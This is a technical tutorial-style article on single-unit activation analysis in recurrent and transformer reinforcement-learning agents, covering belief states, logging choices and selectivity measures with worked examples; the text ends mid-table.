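# Single-unit activation analysis in recurrent and transformer agents: finding units that track latent state, reward or chosen action

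## Agents, units and the variables they may track

Single-unit activation analysis is a method for studying a trained neural network one unit at a time. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A unit is one entry in that list. The analyst runs the network on a task, records the unit's value over time, and compares it with what was happening in the task at each moment. A unit whose value is high whenever some condition holds, and low otherwise, may be related to that condition.

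Most of the networks studied here are agents, systems that choose actions and are affected by the results. Many were trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward without being shown the right answer. Such an agent can become good at a task while its builders have little idea which facts about the task it has learned. One place to look for those facts is the activity of single units. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers record the firing of single neurons in animals performing a task.

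### The agent's loop

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes the standard setup as a loop. At each step the agent takes in an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. The action also changes the state of the environment, and the next step starts from that new state. The agent's policy is the probability it gives each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive.

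Value is the reward that the agent can expect from a state, or from an action in that state, counting what comes later. The reward prediction error compares that expectation with what happened:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received and V is the value estimate. A positive δ means the outcome was better than expected. Many training algorithms use δ to correct the value estimate and, through it, the policy.

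An agent's observation often does not reveal the whole state of its environment. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot chooses its action from its latest observation alone, it must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. To do better, it needs some record of where it has been and what it has seen. The robot's true position is an example of a latent state, a variable that the task depends on and the agent has to infer.

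An ideal reasoner would hold a belief, which is a probability for each possible latent state given its observations and actions so far. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares. After it tries to move east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The belief changes even though the agent's view stays the same, because the calculation includes the agent's past actions.

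Kaelbling and colleagues also state that belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail of the past would raise its expected reward. An agent that does well in a task with hidden variables therefore probably has something in its network that serves the same function, whether or not it takes the form of an explicit probability.

### How networks carry memory

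A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the update as hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where h is the hidden state and x is the input. One of their test tasks is the T-maze. The agent sees at the start whether the treasure lies up or down, walks along a corridor of 50 or 100 squares, and must turn towards the treasure at the end. Nothing in the corridor repeats the cue, so h has to retain it.

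The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with controls on what survives. Its memory is a vector c, and at every step the network computes three sets of gates, numbers between 0 and 1:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ  and  hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f multiplies each entry of the old memory, so a value near 1 keeps the entry and a value near 0 erases it. The input gate i sets how much of a new candidate value g is added. The output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in h, which later layers take as input. Training shapes the gates and therefore what the agent keeps. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this learnable gating as a strong baseline for agents that need memory.

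A transformer keeps a separate entry for each past input within a window, called its context, instead of a running summary. It combines these entries through attention. The network compares a vector computed from the current input with one computed from each past entry, turns the similarity scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the entries' contents. Each attention step adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. Small feedforward networks called MLPs, placed between the attention steps, also add their results to it. A single MLP neuron or a single coordinate of the residual stream counts as a unit.

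Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* that a recurrent policy can in principle depend on the whole past, while a transformer policy has a limited context. Their transformer agents could still use distant information within that context, such as a cue from 1,500 steps earlier in a T-maze variant.

LSTMs and transformers store past information differently, which affects where a unit that tracks a latent state may be found. An LSTM must keep its estimate of the state, or the evidence for it, in its memory vector at every step or lose it. A transformer can leave the evidence in the entries for past steps and recompute the estimate at each step, so the estimate may appear only in layers after attention has combined the evidence.

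Agents use both recurrent networks and transformers. *Towards mental time travel* (2021) described most agent memories at the time as LSTM-based and transformers as a recent arrival. According to *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), transformers have had less effect on reinforcement learning than on supervised sequence modelling, partly because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. Some agents combine the two designs. In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) built an agent in which an LSTM receives the previous action and reward and serves as working memory, while a transformer block attends to stored experiences from the same episode.

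### Recordings from single neurons

Neuroscientists studied what single cells track well before anyone did so in these agents. Jensen recounts the best-known example for reward. In 1997, Schultz and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire according to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, which is the δ in the formula above. Later findings suggest that dopamine activity also reflects salience and movement.

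The standard reference for more abstract variables is *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules* (Wallis, Anderson and Miller, 2001). Wallis and colleagues trained two monkeys to switch between two rules. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, a second one. Under the "match" rule it had to release a lever if the two pictures were the same, and under the "nonmatch" rule if they differed. A cue at the start of each trial signalled which rule applied. The monkeys could do this with pictures they had never seen before, so they had learned the rules rather than a list of responses.

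Of the 492 neurons recorded, 200 (41%) fired at different rates under the two rules, regardless of the picture or cue. One of them fired about 25 times a second during the wait under the match rule and about 13 times a second under the nonmatch rule. Only 14% of the neurons fired at rates that depended on which picture was shown. A neuron's selectivity is how much its activity differs between the values of a task variable, and the term means the same for artificial units.

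The experiment's design strengthens the result. A neuron that fires more under the match rule might be responding to the cue, the reward or the coming movement instead of the rule. To separate the rule from the cue, Wallis and colleagues gave each rule two cues from different senses (for one monkey, a drop of juice and a blue background both meant "match"), while cues for opposite rules could share a sense. During the wait, the monkey could not yet know whether it would have to release the lever, so the neuron's activity could not reflect the coming movement. The monkey also did about equally well under both rules, so it had no reason to expect more reward under one of them. AlKhamissi and colleagues cited this study as the precedent for their search for abstract task variables in single units of their agent.

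### A two-armed task with a hidden state

The same difficulty arises for an artificial agent in a small invented task. On each trial, the agent picks one of two slot-machine arms, labelled +1 and −1, and its choice a is the label of that arm. The hidden state s is the label of the arm that is currently good, and it occasionally flips without any signal. The reward r is +1 with probability 0.8 for the good arm and 0.2 for the other, and −1 otherwise. After training, the agent picks the good arm on 85% of trials.

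The table follows an ideal reasoner through five trials, assuming s flips with probability 0.02 between trials. The expected reward and prediction error cover only the current trial.

| Trial | Hidden state s | Belief that s = +1 | Choice a | Expected reward | Reward r | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.50 | +1 | 0.00 | +1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.79 | +1 | 0.35 | +1 | +0.65 |
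| 3 | −1 | 0.92 | +1 | 0.50 | −1 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.73 | +1 | 0.28 | −1 | −1.28 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.41 | −1 | 0.11 | +1 | +0.89 |

If the first trial is a win on arm +1, the belief that s = +1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because such a win is four times as likely if s = +1 as if s = −1. The state may flip before the next trial, which lowers the belief to 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.79. The good arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and the bad arm −0.6, so the expected reward from arm +1 is 0.6 × (2 × 0.79 − 1), or about 0.35.

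On trial 3 the hidden state has just flipped, and the belief is at its most confident in the wrong state. It falls below one half after two losses. No unit in any network could track the state more accurately than this belief on average, because the network has access only to the history. A unit reported to "follow s" can therefore at most follow an inference about s, with a lag after each flip.

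Some published tasks are similar to this one. Jensen trained a recurrent network on a two-armed bandit whose reward probabilities stay fixed within an episode and change between episodes. The network's weights are fixed during an episode, so it adapts only through its activations, which is called meta-reinforcement learning. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) uses bandits in which each arm has its own switching state. It also uses a task with a single switching state, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and changes sides with probability 0.1 per step. The agent can listen, for a small penalty, before it opens a door.

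The analyst tests whether a unit recorded from the two-armed agent tracks the hidden state s, the reward r or the choice a. Each of these can be confused with a closely related variable. A unit that tracks belief can appear to track s, as the table shows. A unit that tracks the prediction error can appear to track r, because the expected reward never exceeds 0.6 in size and the error therefore always has the same sign as the reward. Only the error's magnitude distinguishes the two. A unit that tracks the agent's value estimate for an arm can appear to track the choice of that arm.

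### Three claims about a unit

Suppose the unit's activation is higher when s = +1 than when s = −1. An analyst who reports this could mean one of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim, that the unit covaries with s, is easy to establish and easy to overrate. Kuo and colleagues argue that training a second network to decode belief from a whole layer's hidden state measures only correlation. In their experiments, this decoding worked even on untrained recurrent networks. A network with random weights still tends to map each history to its own hidden state, and a flexible enough decoder can recover a belief from those states. Single units are open to a simpler version of this problem. If the network receives the last reward as an input, some units will covary with that reward whatever the agent has learned.

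A stronger claim is that the unit carries information about s that no other task variable explains. The agent picks the good arm 85% of the time, so a unit that only copied the choice would agree with s on 85% of trials and could be mistaken for a hidden-state unit. To rule this out, the analyst has to show that the activation still differs with s when the choice and the reward are the same. Wallis and colleagues showed this through the design of their task. With a trained agent, the analyst can also test it statistically afterwards, if the log contains enough trials with the less common combinations of s, choice and reward.

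The third claim is that the agent uses the unit, meaning that the unit's activation helps determine what the agent does. Correlations can make this plausible. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information the hidden states of their recurrent networks carried about belief. In the T-maze with a corridor of 50, networks with more of this information also received more reward, with a correlation of 0.82. In three of their other tasks, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60. When they added variables that were irrelevant to reward, information about those variables fell during training while information about the useful ones rose, as we would expect if the agent uses the information. But the measurements concern whole hidden states, and better training could increase both information and reward without either causing the other.

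Showing that the agent uses a unit requires an intervention, because a unit can carry information about s that no later layer uses. In the two-armed task, the analyst could hold the unit at its usual level for s = −1 and see whether the agent chooses arm −1 more often. Even a clear effect would not show that the unit tracks s rather than the choice, because a unit that tracks only the choice might also influence it.

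## Choosing what to record and what to log

Before computing any statistics, the analyst has to decide which activations to save, when in each step to save them, and which task variables to record with them. These choices partly determine whether a unit appears to track the latent state, the reward or the agent's chosen action. Mistakes are hard to repair afterwards, and a misaligned log produces numbers that look normal.

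### The memory and the output of an LSTM

An LSTM offers two vectors to record, the memory c and the output h. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, write out how the network computes its three gates and the candidate value g from the current input x and its own previous output:

fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Uᶠhₜ₋₁ + bᶠ)

iₜ = σ(Wⁱxₜ + Uⁱhₜ₋₁ + bⁱ)

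oₜ = σ(Wᵒxₜ + Uᵒhₜ₋₁ + bᵒ)

gₜ = tanh(Wᵍxₜ + Uᵍhₜ₋₁ + bᵍ)

W, U and b are learned weights. σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range −1 to 1. These values enter the update of c given earlier, and the output is again hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ).

The policy depends on h. In the agent of *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), which has an LSTM of 192 units, the preferences for each action and the value estimate are both weighted sums of the entries of h. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) describes c as an unexposed memory vector. An analyst should therefore record h to find out what can affect the choice at this step, and c to find out what the agent has stored. The two can differ a great deal. In the T-maze, a unit could hold the cue in c along the whole corridor while its output gate stays near 0. Its entry in h would then be close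 to 0 until the junction, so from h alone the cue would seem to have disappeared and come back.

The range of h is also limited to between −1 and 1, while c can keep growing. Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit LSTMs to recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and particular entries of c became counters. Suppose a unit in the two-armed agent counted recent losses in the same way, adding 1 to c each time. With the output gate fully open, h would be 0.76, 0.96, 0.995 and 0.999 after one, two, three and four losses. Because h barely changes after the third loss, the count is much easier to read from c. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) found in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* that once successive values of h were too close for the classifier reading them to distinguish, the network could no longer use its count. The counters in c also tended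 to collapse on long inputs.

A third option is tanh(c), which has the same range as h but without the effect of the output gate. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) used it for LSTMs trained on text and reported a unit that started high on each new line and decayed until the next line break, in effect measuring the line's length. Some forget gates in these networks stayed near 1 almost all the time, which lets a unit add up its inputs with little loss. No output gate was consistently open or shut, so how well h reflects c changes from step to step, and saving the gates as well makes these changes visible.

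In PyTorch, a common neural network library, the standard LSTM module returns h for every step but c only for the last one. To get c at every step, the analyst has to run the network one step at a time, as in PyTorch's example loop for its single-step LSTM. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has only h, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the two.

Many agents have further layers between the recurrent network and the outputs, and recording from these can give different results. Kuo and colleagues put a narrow "bottleneck" layer there and trained mappings in both directions between each layer's states and the ideal beliefs. Even after training, they could not reconstruct the recurrent layer's states well from the beliefs, which suggests that the layer kept details of the history that the belief leaves out. The bottleneck matched the beliefs much better,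 at least in agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward. A unit in a recurrent layer may therefore track details of the past that make no difference to the best action.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every location of an image or game board. In its recurrent version, h and c are grids with a height, a width and a number of channels, and each channel holds the output of one set of weights at every location. A unit is one channel at one location, so a 10 × 10 board with 32 channels gives 3,200 units but only 32 sets of weights. A unit's neighbours in the same channel are near-copies of it rather than independent finds. Averaging a channel over the board gives one number per step, which may be enough for a variable such as the last reward. The average loses information about where the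 channel is active, which could be most of the information in a puzzle such as Sokoban, where the agent pushes boxes across a board.

In a transformer, the usual candidates are the neurons of the MLPs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result scales a fixed vector that the MLP adds back to the stream. The value after the nonlinearity is the one to record, because it affects later layers directly. If the function turns negative numbers into zero, inputs of −0.1 and −5 have the same effect, and a correlation based on the values before the nonlinearity would reflect a difference that never reaches the rest of the network.

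Each coordinate of the residual stream is the sum of what all earlier layers have added to it, so its meaning can change with depth, and the layer must be logged with each activation. Later layers take weighted sums over many coordinates, so there is little reason for a variable to be stored in one coordinate rather than spread across several, and the choice of coordinates therefore matters.

Some agents pool the transformer's outputs before using them, and AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded their transformer units after this pooling. Their network computes 64 numbers for each of the up to 150 experiences in its memory, then keeps the largest value of each number across all experiences. A high pooled value shows that at least one stored experience produced it, but not which one. The largest of 100 values also tends to exceed the largest of 10, so a pooled unit's activation can rise during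 an episode because the memory is filling up.

### Matching activations to events

The agents in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* and *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) receive their previous action and reward as inputs. This is common in agents that must adapt within an episode, because the last outcome is their evidence about the hidden state. A unit in such an agent can therefore copy the last reward or action straight from the input.

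In the two-armed task, hₜ is the activation the agent uses to make its choice on trial t. The table shows what hₜ can and cannot contain.

| Moment in trial t | Latest activation | What the network has received | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | hₜ | Choices and rewards up to trial t − 1 | The same |
| After the choice | hₜ | Still only those up to trial t − 1 | Also the choice aₜ |
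| After the reward, at the next step | hₜ₊₁ | Choices and rewards up to trial t | Also the reward rₜ |

Choosing an action produces no new activation. The agent samples its action from the policy's probabilities, so hₜ can contain the agent's preference but not the result of the draw. The reward first affects the network at the next step, in hₜ₊₁, which the agent also uses to make its next choice. A record of hₜ₊₁ can therefore reflect the reward on trial t, the choice on trial t + 1, or both.

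Suppose a simple agent repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss, and one of its units does nothing but copy the last reward.

| Trial | Choice | Reward | Unit before the choice | Repeat (+1) or switch (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | – | – |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

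An analyst who compares the unit with the reward in the same row finds agreement on only two of five trials and may conclude that the unit is unrelated to reward. The unit matches the last column perfectly, so it appears to encode the upcoming action. It also perfectly matches the reward one row up, which makes it look like a reward unit. The same activations can lead to all three interpretations, depending on how they are aligned with the other columns.

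Papers index rewards differently, which makes this error easy to make. Alver and Precup write rₜ for the reward that follows action aₜ, while Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, write rₜ₊₁ for the same quantity. Column names such as "previous reward" and "reward after this choice" are safer than bare indices. In the two-armed task, the reward is a random draw once the task's hidden state and the choice are fixed, so no earlier activation can predict it. If hₜ still differs reliably between wins and losses on trial t under those conditions, the rewards and activations in the log are misaligned.

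Some models compute more than one internal state per step. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a branching maze with 127 positions. Before each move, its model computes a latent vector from its memory, its current position and the intended action. After the move, it computes a second vector using the new position. The researchers analysed the first vector. A unit in the second could match the new position merely because the model had just received that position as input.

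### What belongs in the log

The log must include the true latent state at every step, which is available in the environment's code but not to the agent. It should also include the belief of an ideal observer, a program given the rules of the task and exactly the observations the agent received. In the two-armed task, this program repeats the belief calculation from the five-trial example on every trial. It must use the agent's actual choices, because an ideal player would have pulled different arms and gathered different evidence.

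Belief is often the better variable to compare with a unit, because no unit can follow the true state through an unsignalled flip. A unit that tracked the belief perfectly would look like a noisy state unit if it were compared with s. Belief also distinguishes the first two trials of the example, at 0.50 and 0.79, while the true state is +1 on both. Storing the belief as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, may also help. Without flips, every win or loss moves the log-odds up or down by the same amount, about 1.39, so the activation of a unit that adds up evidence would vary linearly with them.

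The advantage disappears when the agent can work out the state with certainty. Alver and Precup used a bandit in which one arm always pays and the other never does. They compared an ordinary agent, which keeps its memory between pulls, with one whose memory they reset after every pull. From the second pull on, they told the reset agent which arm was good. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then chose correctly, for an average of 9.5 out of 10. Alver and Precup conclude that the ordinary agent's activity serves as a belief about the task. The result is consistent with this, but one pull reveals the good arm with certainty, so an agent that stored only which arm wins would have scored the same.

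The log should include the policy probabilities because the sampled action is a noisy sign of the agent's preference. When the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, a unit that tracked the preference exactly would match the sampled action only slightly more than half the time. The log should also include the value output, so that the analyst can calculate a prediction error from the agent's own expectations, which may differ from the ideal observer's. It should record the inputs as the network received them, after any rescaling, because a unit that copies an input will copy that version.

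Episode and step numbers let an analyst keep whole episodes together when fitting a model on some steps and testing it on others. Episodes should not be split because neighbouring steps share a hidden state and much of their history. The numbers also show when the memory was reset, which is not always obvious. In Alver and Precup's bandit, for example, each pull counts as an episode, but the ordinary agent's h and c carry over from one pull to the next.

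The log should include the random seed, which identifies the trained network. If two networks differ only in seed, unit 12 in one has no particular connection with unit 12 in the other, even if the two perform equally well. The log should also include how the agent behaved during training. Shilova and colleagues varied how often their agent switched from exploring the maze to seeking reward. Across 30 seeds, the latent vectors of agents that explored more reflected the maze's layout more clearly, although the architecture, maze and training objective were the same.

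### Tasks with an exactly known state

This logging requires a task whose hidden state the analyst can compute. It also leaves open whether the agent has learned that state, and high reward is weak evidence that it has. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured reward and state learning separately, using finite automata. A finite automaton is always in one of a few states, and each symbol it receives moves it to a next state by a fixed rule. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

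On each step the agent picks the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it is in control, and how much time remains. It never sees the state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Because the rules are known, Allchin could work backwards from the final step to the best achievable success rate:

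V(q, r) = ½ · max V(next state, r − 1) + ½ · average V(next state, r − 1)

Here q is the current state, r is the number of steps left, and the maximum and average are both taken over the possible symbols. Dividing the agent's success rate by this optimum gives a reward score, where 1 means the agent matches the optimum.

Allchin trained a linear probe to predict the automaton's state from the network's activations, keeping each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set. The probe's score is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. As a third measurement, Allchin trained a GRU of the same kind directly to report the state. It did so with perfect accuracy, so any shortfall in the agents came from what they had learned rather than from a limit of their architecture.

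The probe score and the reward did not always match. On a task in which the last four symbols had to be 1000, the probe scored 0.62 above the baseline, but the agent earned only 0.41 of the optimal reward. On an automaton derived from the checksum in product barcodes, the agent also earned little reward, but the probe scored only 0.03 above the baseline. Reward alone would not have distinguished an agent that tracked the state but played badly from one that did not track it.

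Task structure also mattered. In what Allchin calls permutation automata, no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep a running count and cannot rely on recent symbols alone. Of 103 randomly generated automata of this kind, 86 produced agents that failed the state probe, compared with 20 of 50 others. Parity illustrates a possible reason. A single later random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries almost no information about whether an early action was right. Most of the 106 agents that failed the probe also earned little reward, and only 2 reached 85% of the optimal reward.

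For single-unit work, this suggests probing the whole layer first. A linear probe would succeed if even one unit reliably separated the states, so if the probe clearly fails, searching that layer's units is pointless. If it succeeds, the information is somewhere in the layer but may be spread over many units. Automata cannot be used to distinguish a unit that tracks belief from one that tracks the state, because the symbols the agent has seen fully determine the state.

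### How the action enters the network

Schlegel and colleagues (2023) also used a task with a known state, and found that a detail of the network's input can affect what its hidden state separates. In their Ring World, ten positions form a circle and only one looks different. The agent moves at random in either direction and learns to predict when it will see the marked position, so it has to keep track of how far it has moved.

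One study compared two ways of feeding in the previous action. In the additive version, each action adds its own fixed vector to the weighted inputs before the nonlinearity. In the multiplicative version, each action selects its own weight matrix, so the same action can change the hidden state differently depending on where the agent is. With roughly equal numbers of weights, the multiplicative network predicted better.

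Schlegel and colleagues recorded 1,000 steps of hidden states, projected them onto a plane with t-SNE, and coloured the points first by true position and then by previous action. In the additive network's best run, the points grouped strongly by action and somewhat by position. In its median run, they did not separate by position. The multiplicative network's points grouped mainly by position in both its best and median runs. These are visual judgements from a few runs, and t-SNE can distort distances. Still, an analyst searching the additive network for single units might find many that track the last action and few that track position, partly because of how its designers fed in the action.

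The effect depends on the task. In an ordinary T-maze, where the agent's later actions don't change what the cue means, networks without any action input did as well as the others. When Schlegel and colleagues changed the maze so that the agent had to turn and its view depended on the direction it faced, those networks failed to learn and the multiplicative ones did best. The log should therefore include how the action enters the network, along with the seed and layer.

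## Scoring how selective a unit is

Once the log is complete, the analyst can score each unit by how strongly its activation depends on a task variable. Researchers use several such scores, which can give different results for the same unit.

One unit from the two-armed agent is recorded at the step after each outcome. Its activation averages 0.6 after a win and 0.2 after a loss, with a standard deviation of 0.3 each time. Wins and losses are equally common, and the activations in each class are normally distributed. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the means after wins and losses, and s is the standard deviation. The unit counts as "on" when its activation is above 0.4, the midpoint between the means. The last column shows the scores after the analyst subtracts 1 from every activation and from the threshold.

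| Measure | Formula | As recorded | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | m₁ and m₂ | 0.6 and 0.2 | −0.4 and −0.8 |
| Selectivity index | (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂) | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| d′ | (m₁ − m₂) / s | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random win has a higher activation than a random loss | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Correlation | Covariance / product of standard deviations | 0.55 | 0.55 |
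| Regression t-value, 100 trials | Slope / standard error | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Mutual information, on or off | Uncertainty about the outcome before seeing the unit − uncertainty after | 0.185 bits | 0.185 bits |
| Jaccard overlap with "win" | Trials with both / trials with either | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The subtraction makes no difference to how well the unit separates wins from losses, yet the selectivity index changes sign.

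### Tuning curves

A tuning curve gives the unit's mean activation for each value of a variable. If the variable is whether the agent won or lost, the curve has only two points. For a graded variable such as belief, the analyst divides the range into bins and takes the mean in each. The curve can show patterns that a single score misses. For example, if a unit becomes more active as the agent grows more certain of either state, its curve against the belief that s = +1 is U-shaped, and its correlation with that belief may be close to zero.

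Shilova and colleagues made tuning curves for position in their branching maze by averaging each unit's activity over all visits to each location. Some units were active throughout a large branch, and others at a single dead end or along one path.

A tuning curve leaves out the spread of activations around each mean. If a unit's mean activation is 0.6 for wins and 0.2 for losses, the curve is the same whether the standard deviation is 0.03 or 3. The unit separates wins from losses almost perfectly at 0.03 and barely at all at 3.

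### The selectivity index

The selectivity index comes from neuroscience, where firing rates are never negative, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 0.5 means that m₁ is three times m₂. For variables with more than two values, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) used the highest class mean as m₁ and the mean across all other classes as m₂. The unit activations in that study were also never negative.

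Many units in agents can, including the outputs of an LSTM, and the index then depends on where zero happens to lie. If the analyst subtracts 0.39 from the example unit's activations, the means become 0.21 and −0.19 and the index is 20. If the analyst subtracts 0.4, the denominator is zero. *Feature contamination* (2024) uses a variant with absolute values in the denominator:

(μₘₐₓ − μ) / (|μₘₐₓ| + |μ| + ε)

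Here μₘₐₓ is the highest class mean, μ is the average of all class means, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the score still depends on where zero lies. The example unit scores 0.2 as recorded and almost 1 after 0.5 is subtracted from its activations.

The index also does not account for spread, so it can be high for a unit that is almost never active. A unit that is active after one win in 5,000 and never after a loss has an index of 1, but its correlation with the outcome is 0.01. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) likewise note in *Selectivity considered harmful* that a network can maximise the index by making its activations sparse.

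Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, applied the index to an agent with 380 LSTM units in a T-shaped maze. Halfway up the stem, the agent receives a low or high tone that indicates which arm holds the reward. It reaches the junction five steps later. Jude and Hennig computed two indices for each unit:

turn index = (right − left) / (right + left)

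phase index = (cue − choice) / (cue + choice)

"Right" is the unit's mean activity between the tone and the junction on trips that end in a right turn, and "left" is the same mean for trips that end in a left turn. "Cue" and "choice" are its activity at the tone and at the junction, averaged over both kinds of trip. More units had a large phase index than a large turn index, which matches earlier recordings from the rat hippocampus.

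A large phase index is weaker evidence of memory than a large turn index. The agent's input at the tone differs from its input at the junction, so a unit can have a large phase index just by responding to current input. After the tone, left and right trips give the agent the same input until the turn, so a large turn index generally requires memory. Jude and Hennig also don't describe how they handled negative activations, which could distort both indices.

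### d′ and the area under the ROC curve

d′ ("d-prime") takes spread into account by dividing the difference between the means by the standard deviation. If the two classes have different spreads, s is the square root of the average of their variances. d′ works best when the activations in each class are roughly normal, because a few extreme values can inflate s and hide a difference that holds on most trials.

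The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, doesn't depend on that assumption. The analyst moves a threshold across the range of activations and plots the share of wins above it against the share of losses above it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen win has a higher activation than a randomly chosen loss, with ties counted as half. A unit unrelated to the outcome has an AUC of 0.5. For normal distributions with equal spread, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.83 here. Because only the order of activations matters, an LSTM unit has the same AUC whether the analyst uses c or tanh(c), though its d′ may differ.

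Neither measure accounts for how rare a class is. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier AlexNet that looked like a Monarch butterfly detector. Its selectivity index was 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were Monarchs. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 Monarch images did not activate it at all.

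Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, by maximising the share of Monarchs above it plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The unit scored 0.82 out of 1, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs, because Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the images. Similarly, a unit in an agent could have a high AUC for a rare event even if the event is absent most of the times the unit is active.

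When a variable is rare, some scores can also be high even if it matches the unit poorly. Suppose a unit is 1 after any two losses in a row, which happens on 200 of 10,000 trials, and 0 otherwise. The analyst compares it with a narrower variable, two losses in a row on arm +1, which covers only 100 of those trials. The AUC is still 0.995 and the difference in means is 0.99. The poor match shows up only in the correlation, which is 0.70, and the Jaccard overlap, which is 0.50.

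Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores for this kind of failure. They started with units whose correct label was known, then either removed half of the positive labels or added an equal number of false ones, and checked whether each score fell. Only five scores passed both tests, including correlation, Jaccard overlap and the area under the precision–recall curve. That curve plots the share of "on" trials that belong to the class against the share of the class's trials on which the unit is on. AUC and the difference in means failed, mainly because of rare labels. AUC is therefore reasonable for wins and losses but risky for rare events.

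### Correlation and regression

When the two classes are the same size, the correlation between a unit and a two-valued variable is d′/√(d′² + 4), or 0.55 for the example unit. Its square, 0.31, is the share of the unit's variance that the outcome accounts for. In a second test by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation was the best of the scores at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. They suggest that scores that treat a unit as either "on" or "off" did worse because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every unit.

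Correlation depends on how common each class is. If only 2% of trials were wins, the example unit's correlation would fall to 0.18, but its d′ and AUC would stay the same. Correlation is useful for comparing many units on one variable, but less suitable for judging whether a unit tracks a common variable more closely than a rare one.

A regression fits the equation a = b₀ + b₁v + error, where a is the activation and v is the variable. The t-value is the slope b₁ divided by its standard error. With two equal classes and n trials, t = d′√n/2, which is 6.7 for 100 trials and 67 for 10,000. Because t grows with the number of trials even when the unit is the same, it measures the evidence for a relationship rather than the strength of that relationship. It also assumes that trials are independent, which steps within an episode are not. The main advantage of regression is that the analyst can add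 other task variables to the equation.

In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) used regression to count selective units. Their agent watches noisy moving dots and reports whether they are drifting left or right. Each dot moves in the true direction with a probability called the coherence, and otherwise jumps to a random place. A convolutional network (CNN) processes the images and feeds an LSTM of 128 units.

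For each CNN unit, Wispinski and colleagues regressed mean activity on coherence, once for leftward and once for rightward motion. They called the unit selective for a direction if the slope had a p-value below 0.05. For LSTM units, they instead used the change in activity from motion onset to the first full step of motion. The reported shares of selective units are averages over ten trained agents.

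| Units | Left only | Right only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
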